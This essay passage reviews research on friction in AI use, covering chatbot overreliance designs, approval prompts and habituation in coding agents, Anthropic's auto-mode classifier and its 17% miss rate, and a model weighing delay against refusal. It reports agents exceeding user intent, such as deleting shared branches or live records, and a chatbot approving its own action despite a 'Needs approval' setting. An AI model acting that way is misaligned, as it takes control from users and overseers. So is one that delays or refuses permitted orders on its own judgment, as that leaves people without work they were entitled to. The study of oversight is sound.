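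They illustrate the problem with a tweet inviting people to watch a "street style shooting" at Oxford Circus in London, meaning a fashion shoot. Within minutes other users were warning of gunfire. The argument applies less well to WhatsApp's forward button, which sends an exact copy, so forwarding doesn't change whether a message is true. After ten forwards, the one-chat limit slows correct health advice as much as a doctored photograph.

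## Delays and added effort in AI chatbots

Friction in a chatbot, unlike a forwarding limit, is meant to keep people thinking while an AI system helps them. If people only wait longer for an answer and then copy it, the friction has wasted their time.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, call the problem overreliance, which means relying on an AI system beyond what it can do well, either by accepting wrong answers or by delegating decisions inappropriately. In one of their examples, lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that a chatbot had invented. Overreliance is a behavior, usually unintended, rather than a feeling of trust, so a lawyer who distrusts chatbots may still paste in a citation late at night.

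A warning is the mildest remedy. Chen and Schmidt cite the note under ChatGPT's input box that encourages users to verify information. The note requires no time or effort, so users can easily get used to it and stop noticing it. Researchers have therefore tested steps that users cannot ignore but that still let them get the AI's help.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an early experiment, tested three ways to make people reason for themselves before taking an AI system's advice. In one, participants decided for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their decision. In another, the suggestion stayed hidden until they asked for it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

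These designs reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation of the AI's suggestion did. But people's trust in a system and their liking for it did not correspond to how well they performed with it, so a company that chose designs by user ratings might discard the ones that work. The designs also most helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who are probably not the people who most need help.

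*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested selective friction with 100 people, who answered multiple-choice questions in four subjects and could click a button to see an AI model's answer. Participants first took a short quiz. In the friction group, anyone who outscored the AI in a subject then had to click a second button to see its answers in that subject. A message beside the button compared the two scores and asked whether they really wanted to see the answer.

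| Subject | AI's accuracy | People given friction, out of 53 | Accuracy in the group without friction | Accuracy in the friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Elementary mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

People in the friction group looked at the AI's answers less often in every subject, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The drop in biology was surprising because those questions did not require a second click. Biology was also the subject in which the AI was most worth consulting. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who had learned the AI was poor at mathematics assumed it was poor at biology too, or that the comparison made them more confident in themselves. Friction on one kind of request can therefore discourage useful requests of another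 kind.

The message makes it hard to tell whether the extra click mattered. One participant said the prompt was a major factor because it showed that they were twice as likely as the AI to be right. That information might have worked just as well without a second button. The AI was also an old model that the researchers had deliberately weakened in two subjects. Current models would get nearly all of these questions right, so a rule that adds friction only where the user outscores the AI would now rarely apply.

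### Six designs on the same people

In August 2026 Helen Chen and Katy Gero published a broader comparison, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They reviewed 73 designs from 24 papers and sorted most of them by whether they prompt the user to contribute, restrict access to the answer or change the answer. They then built two new designs of each kind.

Some designs aimed to draw more from the user. Think Multiplier required prompts of at least 20 words and kept each reply to about half the length of the prompt, while User Echo made people draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. Other designs restricted access to a reply the chatbot had already written. Hold Reveal showed it only while the user held down four keys, which took both hands, and Timer Lockout showed it for 15 seconds at a time and blocked copying. Others changed the answer itself.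 Less is More gave one sentence per turn, and Elenchus responded only with questions.

Twenty-four people each wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They wrote one text with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. After each text they rated their workload and how much the writing felt like their own. Later they did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, then tried to reproduce their texts and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

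The table shows the average difference from the ordinary chatbot. With that chatbot, people took 3.15 minutes, rated their ownership at 2 out of 5 and scored 0.38 out of 1 for recall.

| Design | Extra minutes | Extra workload | Extra ownership | Extra recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | 3.4 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.23 |
| User Echo | About 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Hold Reveal | About 2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
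| Timer Lockout | About 2 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Less is More | About 2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.21 |
| Elenchus | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| No AI | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.50 |

All six designs increased workload, time and the sense of ownership. Five improved recall, but only Less is More and Elenchus significantly improved people's ability to recognise their own sentences. About 15 of the 24 participants recognised their sentence after using the ordinary chatbot, compared with 23 after Elenchus and all 24 after Less is More. Neither design supplied a finished paragraph, so people had to put much of the text together themselves. People tend to have a better memory for words they have produced than for words they have only read.

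The bottom row of the table shows that writing without AI was quicker than using any of the six designs, and it produced more ownership and better recall. Only User Echo was less work than writing alone. For a text this short, someone who wanted to remember it and feel that it was theirs would have done better to write it without AI.

Chen and Gero did not grade the texts, so that comparison leaves out quality, which the AI may have improved. The AI might also help more on a longer task. Because 24 people used each design for a few minutes, the study is better evidence of how people react to friction than of how the designs rank.

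### When effort becomes an obstacle

Before the experiment, Chen and Gero tried hiding each reply until a long wait had passed, but dropped the idea. Because chatbot conversations consist of many short turns, a long wait at every turn seemed disproportionate and likely to feel like a punishment. They thought such waits better suited to tools that help people stop using something, such as the app *one sec*. They did not test this design judgment in the experiment.

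Chen and Gero also rejected shaking text, random capital letters and symbols in place of nouns. These slowed reading, but readers spent the extra effort deciphering the words instead of thinking about what they meant. They call friction productive when it directs effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the reply.

Some of the designs that they kept failed that test for some people. Timer Lockout could hide a reply before people had finished reading it, and one participant became preoccupied with coping with the sudden loss of information. Think Multiplier caused the largest rise in frustration. One person complained about having to enter 100 words to get 50 back. Others met the requirement without doing the thinking, as Twitter users did when they filled a comment box with a single word. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in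 text that the chatbot had written earlier.

Elenchus's questions helped people who had not yet formed a view by suggesting directions to explore, but frustrated a participant who had already chosen an argument and wanted facts to support it. Many participants said they would like to switch between questions and direct help. This option would avoid slowing people who have already done the thinking, but people who rely on the chatbot too much could also turn the questions off.

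User Echo caused the least frustration but was the only design that did not significantly improve recall. Once people had written a draft, the chatbot could return a fairly complete text for them to adopt. Chen and Gero suggest that contributing once at the start may not be enough if the user can stop paying attention afterwards.

### Earning access or waiting for it

When a chatbot makes people do some work before it gives them an answer, they also have to wait. In *Who Thinks First?*, an October 2026 study, Xiaotian Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to separate the effort from the delay. They analysed the results of 398 people who wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources.

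The researchers randomly assigned people to write without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a system they call Engage-to-Unlock. The Engage-to-Unlock chatbot at first offered only guidance, such as help developing an idea. It would write text only after the user's draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A language model checked the draft, and a circle on the screen showed progress, with each element counting for half.

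A fourth group, recruited later, started with the same guidance but had a timer instead of a requirement. The researchers matched each member with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group. If that person had unlocked the writing mode after 12 minutes, for example, the member was due to get it after 12 minutes too, regardless of what the member had written by then.

Afterwards, everyone judged, without AI help, eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained an error, either misreporting the evidence or drawing a conclusion it did not support.

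| | Ordinary chatbot | Equal wait | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of the essay matching the chatbot's text | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors both found and correctly classified | 38% | 45% | 44% |

The Engage-to-Unlock group spent longer writing than people who had the ordinary chatbot, but less time judging the passages, so both groups took about 45 minutes in total. The Engage-to-Unlock group also sent more messages and used much less of the chatbot's text. They reported more effort, but not significantly more frustration or disruption. This was better than most of Chen and Gero's designs achieved, perhaps because people using Engage-to-Unlock could get some help from the chatbot throughout. Even after unlocking the writing mode,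 fewer than half of them used it.

Comparing people who had to engage before getting access with people who only had to wait an equal time tests whether the engagement was necessary for these benefits. The two groups spent about the same time writing, used similar amounts of the chatbot's text and reported similar effort, and their accuracy in judging the passages did not differ significantly. Most of the change in the essays therefore also occurred with a timer. The people who had to engage sent more messages and judged the passages almost three minutes faster, and the requirement seems to explain both differences.

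This does not show that time alone is enough. People in both groups could talk to the guidance chatbot while the writing mode was locked, so nobody simply waited. Testing that would require another group with a locked screen and no guidance. The comparison is also less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited the equal-wait group separately, so its members may have differed from the start.

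Only 60 of the 94 people in that group received the writing mode before they finished. A fault in the timer explains 14 of the missing cases. The others either finished early or had a match who never unlocked the writing mode. People who never received it had less text to copy, which may have lowered the group's figure of 25%. The timer also could not detect whether people had started thinking. When the 60 received the writing mode, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument, and 16 had written nothing.

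Su and colleagues suggest that early effort gave the Engage-to-Unlock group a better basis for judging the passages later. This explanation does not easily account for the people who wrote without AI, who did all the work themselves but took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages, compared with 17.4 minutes for the Engage-to-Unlock group. The guidance may have helped in some way that writing alone did not, though the researchers did not test this.

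It is also unclear whether the faster judgments were better. When people in the Engage-to-Unlock group noticed an error, they classified it correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for those who used the ordinary chatbot. Across all the flawed passages, including those where people missed the error, the rates were 44% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

How much time people have may also affect whether a delay helps. *Who Thinks First?* cites an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which early access to AI supported critical thinking when people were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough. The benefits manager has a backlog, so a delay that would help her on a quiet day might make her work worse now.

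### Showing people where to look

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a trial by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture that added friction after an AI had produced its text. The researchers gave business research professionals at Accenture a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in the text.

*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries with the help of ChatGPT's output. *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole) explains the colours used to mark the text. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, blue showed material from the prompt that the AI had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information. Participants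 had to consider what each colour meant instead of accepting the whole text.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see all three colours, only the orange and blue, or no highlighting. Full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. The two-colour version, which the researchers called medium friction, improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time.

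The groups saw different kinds of highlighting as well as different amounts, so the result doesn't show that a medium amount of friction is generally best. Orange and blue marked possible problems, while purple mostly marked text that needed less checking. The two-colour version may have worked well because it left out the least useful information. Chakraborty also calls the tool hypothetical. A real one would have to identify likely errors reliably, and if it could, it might also be able to correct many of them.

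People in all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole reports that Renée Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. But people who saw the highlighting may have been right to say they had learned little if they relied on it to find the errors, and they would then lose the benefit once it was removed. Accenture also has an interest in the result, since it developed the tool and Chakraborty is its chief responsible AI officer.

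### Accepting an answer and giving up a decision

Ibrahim and colleagues include inappropriate delegation of decisions in their definition of overreliance, but these experiments tested only how people use an AI system's answers. The tasks lasted from a few minutes to about three days, and participants kept control throughout, so someone who accepted a bad suggestion on one question could ignore the AI on the next.

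Delegating control removes those later chances. Once the benefits manager has abolished the sign-off, no caseworker sees the individual claims, so a design that makes people think before accepting each answer no longer affects anyone. Any friction has to come before the order takes effect, or give someone a regular reason to review the order afterwards.

Her order is also deliberate, while overreliance is usually unintended. Asking her what happens to a claimant who wants to appeal might still make her think again, but none of these experiments tested that kind of question on an order like hers.

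The reminder that Collins and colleagues used, which told people they were better than the AI at the task, could even have the opposite effect. If the AI system clears claims faster and with fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, an honest comparison would encourage the manager to go ahead.

Friction on individual answers might also make delegating to the AI more attractive. If caseworkers had to record a decision on every claim before seeing the AI's suggestion, the requirement could keep them thinking, but it would also slow the office down and give the manager another reason to remove them from the process. This is speculation, since no participant in these studies had the option of letting the AI take over for good.

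A few existing practices are closer to the manager's case. Chen and Schmidt list Tesla's Autosteer, which requires drivers to hold the steering wheel, so the friction continues after the driver hands over the steering. Stackpole reports that anyone starting an AI project at Accenture must answer four questions about its risk, and that riskier projects automatically get extra oversight. Those questions come before an AI system gets the work, which is when the manager would need them, but they are a company procedure, not an experiment.

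## Approval prompts in AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software, can delete a file or publish a password before anyone sees what it is doing. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which is probably the most widely used form of friction in delegating work to AI.

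Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, and the agent finds that it needs to run a command. It displays the command and waits for approval. If the developer approves, the agent runs the command and continues. If the developer rejects it, the agent has to find another way or wait for instructions. Until the developer answers, the agent does nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's original default was to ask for approval before every file change and every typed command, so developers couldn't leave it to work on a large task unattended.

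With approval prompts, a developer hands work to an AI agent but still decides whether each action goes ahead. The developer has little control, though, if they approve everything without looking.

### A hundred prompts or one plan

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. When the agent sets out a plan for a whole task before starting, users reject the plan 39% of the time.

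The approval rate cannot show this by itself. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times and only one action is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 99, which is a higher rate than real users have.

The same example shows why people might stop reading the prompts. If each command takes 15 seconds to understand, checking all 100 takes 25 minutes, and 99 of the checks find nothing wrong. Someone willing to spend five minutes on the whole session has three seconds for each prompt. People have more reason to keep reading plans, because five minutes is long enough to read one properly and, at the rate Anthropic reports, they will reject about two in five.

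Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe what the agent is trying to achieve. A prompt usually shows a single command, and even a short one can be opaque. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

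A sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program). A plan to delete old branches would probably have looked fine, but the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

People also reject plans because they prefer another design, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that someone has spotted a danger. Users push back on plans thirteen times as often (39% compared with 3%), but this doesn't show that they are thirteen times better at noticing risks.

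### The planted command

To test directly whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

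The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Using both safeguards would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would still have had to answer every prompt.

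Testers also did worse as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to support a change that lets customers run the agent for longer. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers might look harder if their own customer records were at stake. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because the people who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers from the start. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

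These weaknesses make the exact figures doubtful, but they can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. Even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still miss almost half of them.

### How habituation sets in

Security researchers studied habituation to warnings long before AI agents existed. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second exposure and fell further with later ones. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks and found that they obeyed permission warnings less and less (*Tuning out security warnings*, 2018). Compliance fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

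People do heed some warnings, though. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that Firefox users clicked past only a tenth of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a third of warnings about a site's encryption. One likely reason people heed these warnings more than an agent's prompts is that browser warnings appear only occasionally, whereas a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, nearly always for something harmless.

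Habituation within a session cannot fully explain the testers' results, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought the habit from other work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a paid study.

Independent surveys suggest that working developers also approve actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Many developers thus check the code more closely than the agent's actions, some of which, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the code.

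Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the difference remained.

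For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read the prompts carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that frequent prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have approved only out of fatigue.

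Code review, which is slower, shows a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents before it was added to a public software project. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over much the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

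### From approving to interrupting

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

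Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. It argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of oversight than it first appears. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are mostly trying to get the job done, although a user watching closely enough to correct the agent may also notice a danger.

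An interruption can save an hour of misdirected work, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database. The study found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. Correcting mistakes afterwards may therefore be enough for most actions, but irreversible mistakes have to be prevented before the agent acts.

### Checks that stop only risky actions

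By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had loosened the approval prompts or switched them off. Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, lets most actions go ahead and uses an AI model to decide which ones to stop.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions, such as searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Before any other action runs, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs on the side of blocking. If it leans toward blocking, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it.

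When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, often without involving the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick judgment alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower step cut this to 0.4%, but it also made the check miss more dangerous actions. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

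In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. On 22 October the company announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

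To support the change, Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is less convincing than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.72 per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63 in manual mode. Without knowing how often each kind of session was flagged, nobody can tell which mode led to more harm overall.

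In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### What other companies' agents do

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar check and has made it the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Cursor reports that its check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at all. These figures measure how often the check interrupts people, not how many dangerous actions it catches.

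For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied at least partly on frequent prompts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offered an automated reviewer, but it was off by default. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser.

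Michael and Roesner also found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself when the user had chosen "Needs approval". In one test it created a draft email without asking, and users could turn this behaviour off only by blocking the tool completely. They conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or automated decisions that users can barely see or control. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

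Hall, of the news site 9to5Mac, reports that OpenAI at one point opted out of automated approval for the most powerful version of its GPT-5.6 model as an extra precaution.

### Better aim or one more decision handed over

These checks can be seen as better-targeted friction, because they slow the few actions that look dangerous, while the old prompts slowed every action equally. If people caught only about one danger in seven, replacing their approvals with a check that catches most dangers removes little protection. People can then focus on plans and results.

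Another view is that people have delegated more control to AI, because an AI model now decides whether an action is safe and whether the user agreed to it. The company that makes the agent also writes the check's default rules, although customers can add their own. Since August, many users have handed over these decisions by leaving a setting unchanged.

Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends partly on what people do with the attention they save. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent test in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

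Some participants approved or rejected each of the 18 actions. Others used an AI filter that let eight harmless actions through and showed approval prompts for the other 10, including all seven that overstepped. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | AI filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
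| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Removing harmless prompts did not make people better at stopping overstepping actions, even though those actions made up 70% of the remaining prompts. The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions when prompted.

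Eighteen actions are too few for much habituation, so the experiment does not show what happens over a working day, when cutting harmless prompts might help more. Some of the approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but few people would mind. Yan also added participants to the group with its own rules after the initial random assignment, which makes that comparison less reliable. Still, the results do not support the hope that people will examine prompts more closely just because there are fewer of them.

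Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the approval requests they did receive, and that only 20% of all the developers kept or audited a record of their agents' actions. If few people review what an automated check lets through, its mistakes may go unnoticed for a long time.

The case for automated checks is strong for routine commands, because the human judgement they replace was mostly a formality and anyone who wants the prompts can turn them back on. The case is weaker for actions with serious consequences, where a careful person might notice something the check would miss.

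Automated checks would probably do nothing about the benefits manager's order. They are designed to stop an agent from doing destructive things or exceeding its instructions. Removing the caseworkers' sign-off only changes settings and deletes no data, and her message tells the assistant exactly what to do, so it would satisfy a check for the user's consent. An ordinary approval prompt would be little better, because it would ask her to confirm an instruction she had just given, probably among dozens of requests about files and settings.

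## When friction drives people elsewhere

The benefits manager would hardly notice one more approval prompt, but if the assistant made her wait a week before removing the caseworkers' sign-off, she might switch to a rival that would do it immediately. So whether friction is worth adding depends heavily on leakage, the share of people who respond to it by getting the same thing elsewhere.

### Comparing friction with refusal

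Let L be leakage, and let d be the share of those who stay and then change their minds. Friction prevents

(1 − L) × d

of the choices it slows. A refusal prevents every choice except those that people go on to make elsewhere, so if R is the leakage from a refusal, it prevents 1 − R. R is usually higher than L, because someone who meets a delay can wait it out, while someone who meets a refusal has to go elsewhere or give up.

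The table covers 100 managers who give an order like hers. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured L, d or R for such orders.

| | Get it elsewhere | Wait and go ahead | Do not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, with L = 0.1 and d = 0.2 | 10 | 72 | 18 |
| Refusal, with R = 0.9 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Refusal, with R = 0.7 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Friction prevents 18% of the orders. Refusal prevents 10% if nine in ten managers find another way, and 30% if seven in ten do. The two prevent the same share when 82% of managers find another way (R = 0.82). Refusal is therefore more effective where alternatives are scarce, but friction can be more effective where a rival that will comply is easy to find.

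Some of the prevented choices would have been sound. Suppose 20 of the 100 orders are mistakes, and managers with mistaken and sound orders are equally likely to leave. Of those who wait, two-thirds with a mistaken order drop it, compared with one in twelve with a sound order. Friction then prevents 12 mistakes and 6 sound orders, while a refusal with R = 0.7 prevents 6 mistakes and 24 sound orders. Friction stops fewer orders but twice as many mistakes. That advantage depends on the delay helping people tell good orders from bad. If they dropped the same number of orders at random, friction would prevent fewer than four mistakes.

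d and L also tend to rise together, because a longer wait gives people more time to reconsider and more reason to leave. If a day's wait produces the values in the table, and a month's wait raises d to 0.35 and L to 0.6, the month's wait prevents only 14% of the orders.

### Gun buyers near a state border

The best measurement of leakage comes from American gun laws, because some people who face a waiting period live a short drive from a state without one. *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) uses county death records from 1991 to 2019 and each county's distance to the nearest state with no waiting period. It adjusts for each county's demographics and for other state gun laws, using a database that ICPSR describes as covering 134 laws in 14 categories.

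According to Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, 24 states, including the District of Columbia, had a waiting period in 1992, and 17 had one in 2019. When a state dropped its waiting period, counties across the border became closer to a gun shop without one, even if their own state's law stayed the same.

Counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period saw no statistically significant fall in suicides, and the decrease came from counties farther away. The average fall of about 5% in firearm suicides therefore combines places where the law seems to work with places where it may do very little.

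According to Healthcare Economist, Arnold and Priestley also roughly estimated that there would have been about 870 fewer firearm suicides in 2019 if every state had required a waiting period. About 740 of the prevented deaths would have been in states that gained a waiting period. The other 130, or 15%, are the closest available estimate of deaths due to leakage. They would have been in counties that already had a waiting period but were within 50 miles of a state without one.

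The study does not show how many buyers avoided the wait, because it compares death rates and did not track anyone across a border. A statistically insignificant fall may still be real, so leakage near the border could be well below 100%. Border counties may also differ from others in ways the adjustments missed. Federal law generally stops dealers from selling handguns to residents of other states, so much of any leakage would have to involve rifles, shotguns, private sellers or friends.

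If the explanation is right, though, some people in a crisis will drive for up to an hour to avoid waiting a few days. Switching to a different chatbot is much easier, since it only takes opening another browser tab.

### How people rate a chatbot that refuses

Researchers have not tested an openly delayed answer against a refusal, but they have compared refusals with weaker kinds of help. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people each rate a chatbot's replies to eight requests. Each request came with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence.

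The chatbot helped fully, refused outright, refused with a reason, declined but offered information on a safer topic, or gave partial help in the form of general information without usable details. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

| Reply | Likely to keep using the chatbot | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial help | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
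| Refusal with a reason | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Offer of a safer topic | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Partial help reduced people's willingness to keep using the chatbot by 1.21 points, compared with 2.98 for a flat refusal. The partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. Participants rated them at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, presumably because they could not see what the chatbot had left out. The result seems encouraging for friction, which also falls between obeying and refusing, but people may have tolerated partial help partly because they didn't notice it was partial.

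With friction, the person knows about the delay and eventually gets everything they asked for. People might prefer that to a vague answer, or they might resent a visible obstacle more than a hidden one.

How often a chatbot refuses may also matter. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions and answers each. Each participant saw either no refusals, two or four. In half of the groups that saw refusals, the AI system added a short reason, such as having found conflicting information.

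With two refusals, the reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. An explanation that softens an occasional refusal may lose its effect when people are refused repeatedly. However, four refusals out of 18 is still not many, and the study tested only two very short reasons.

People preferred even a false answer to a refusal, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. But their overall opinion of the system was about the same whether it refused four times, twice or never. This score combined 13 questions, including whether they intended to use the system again. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty gave clearly lower ratings to the systems that refused.

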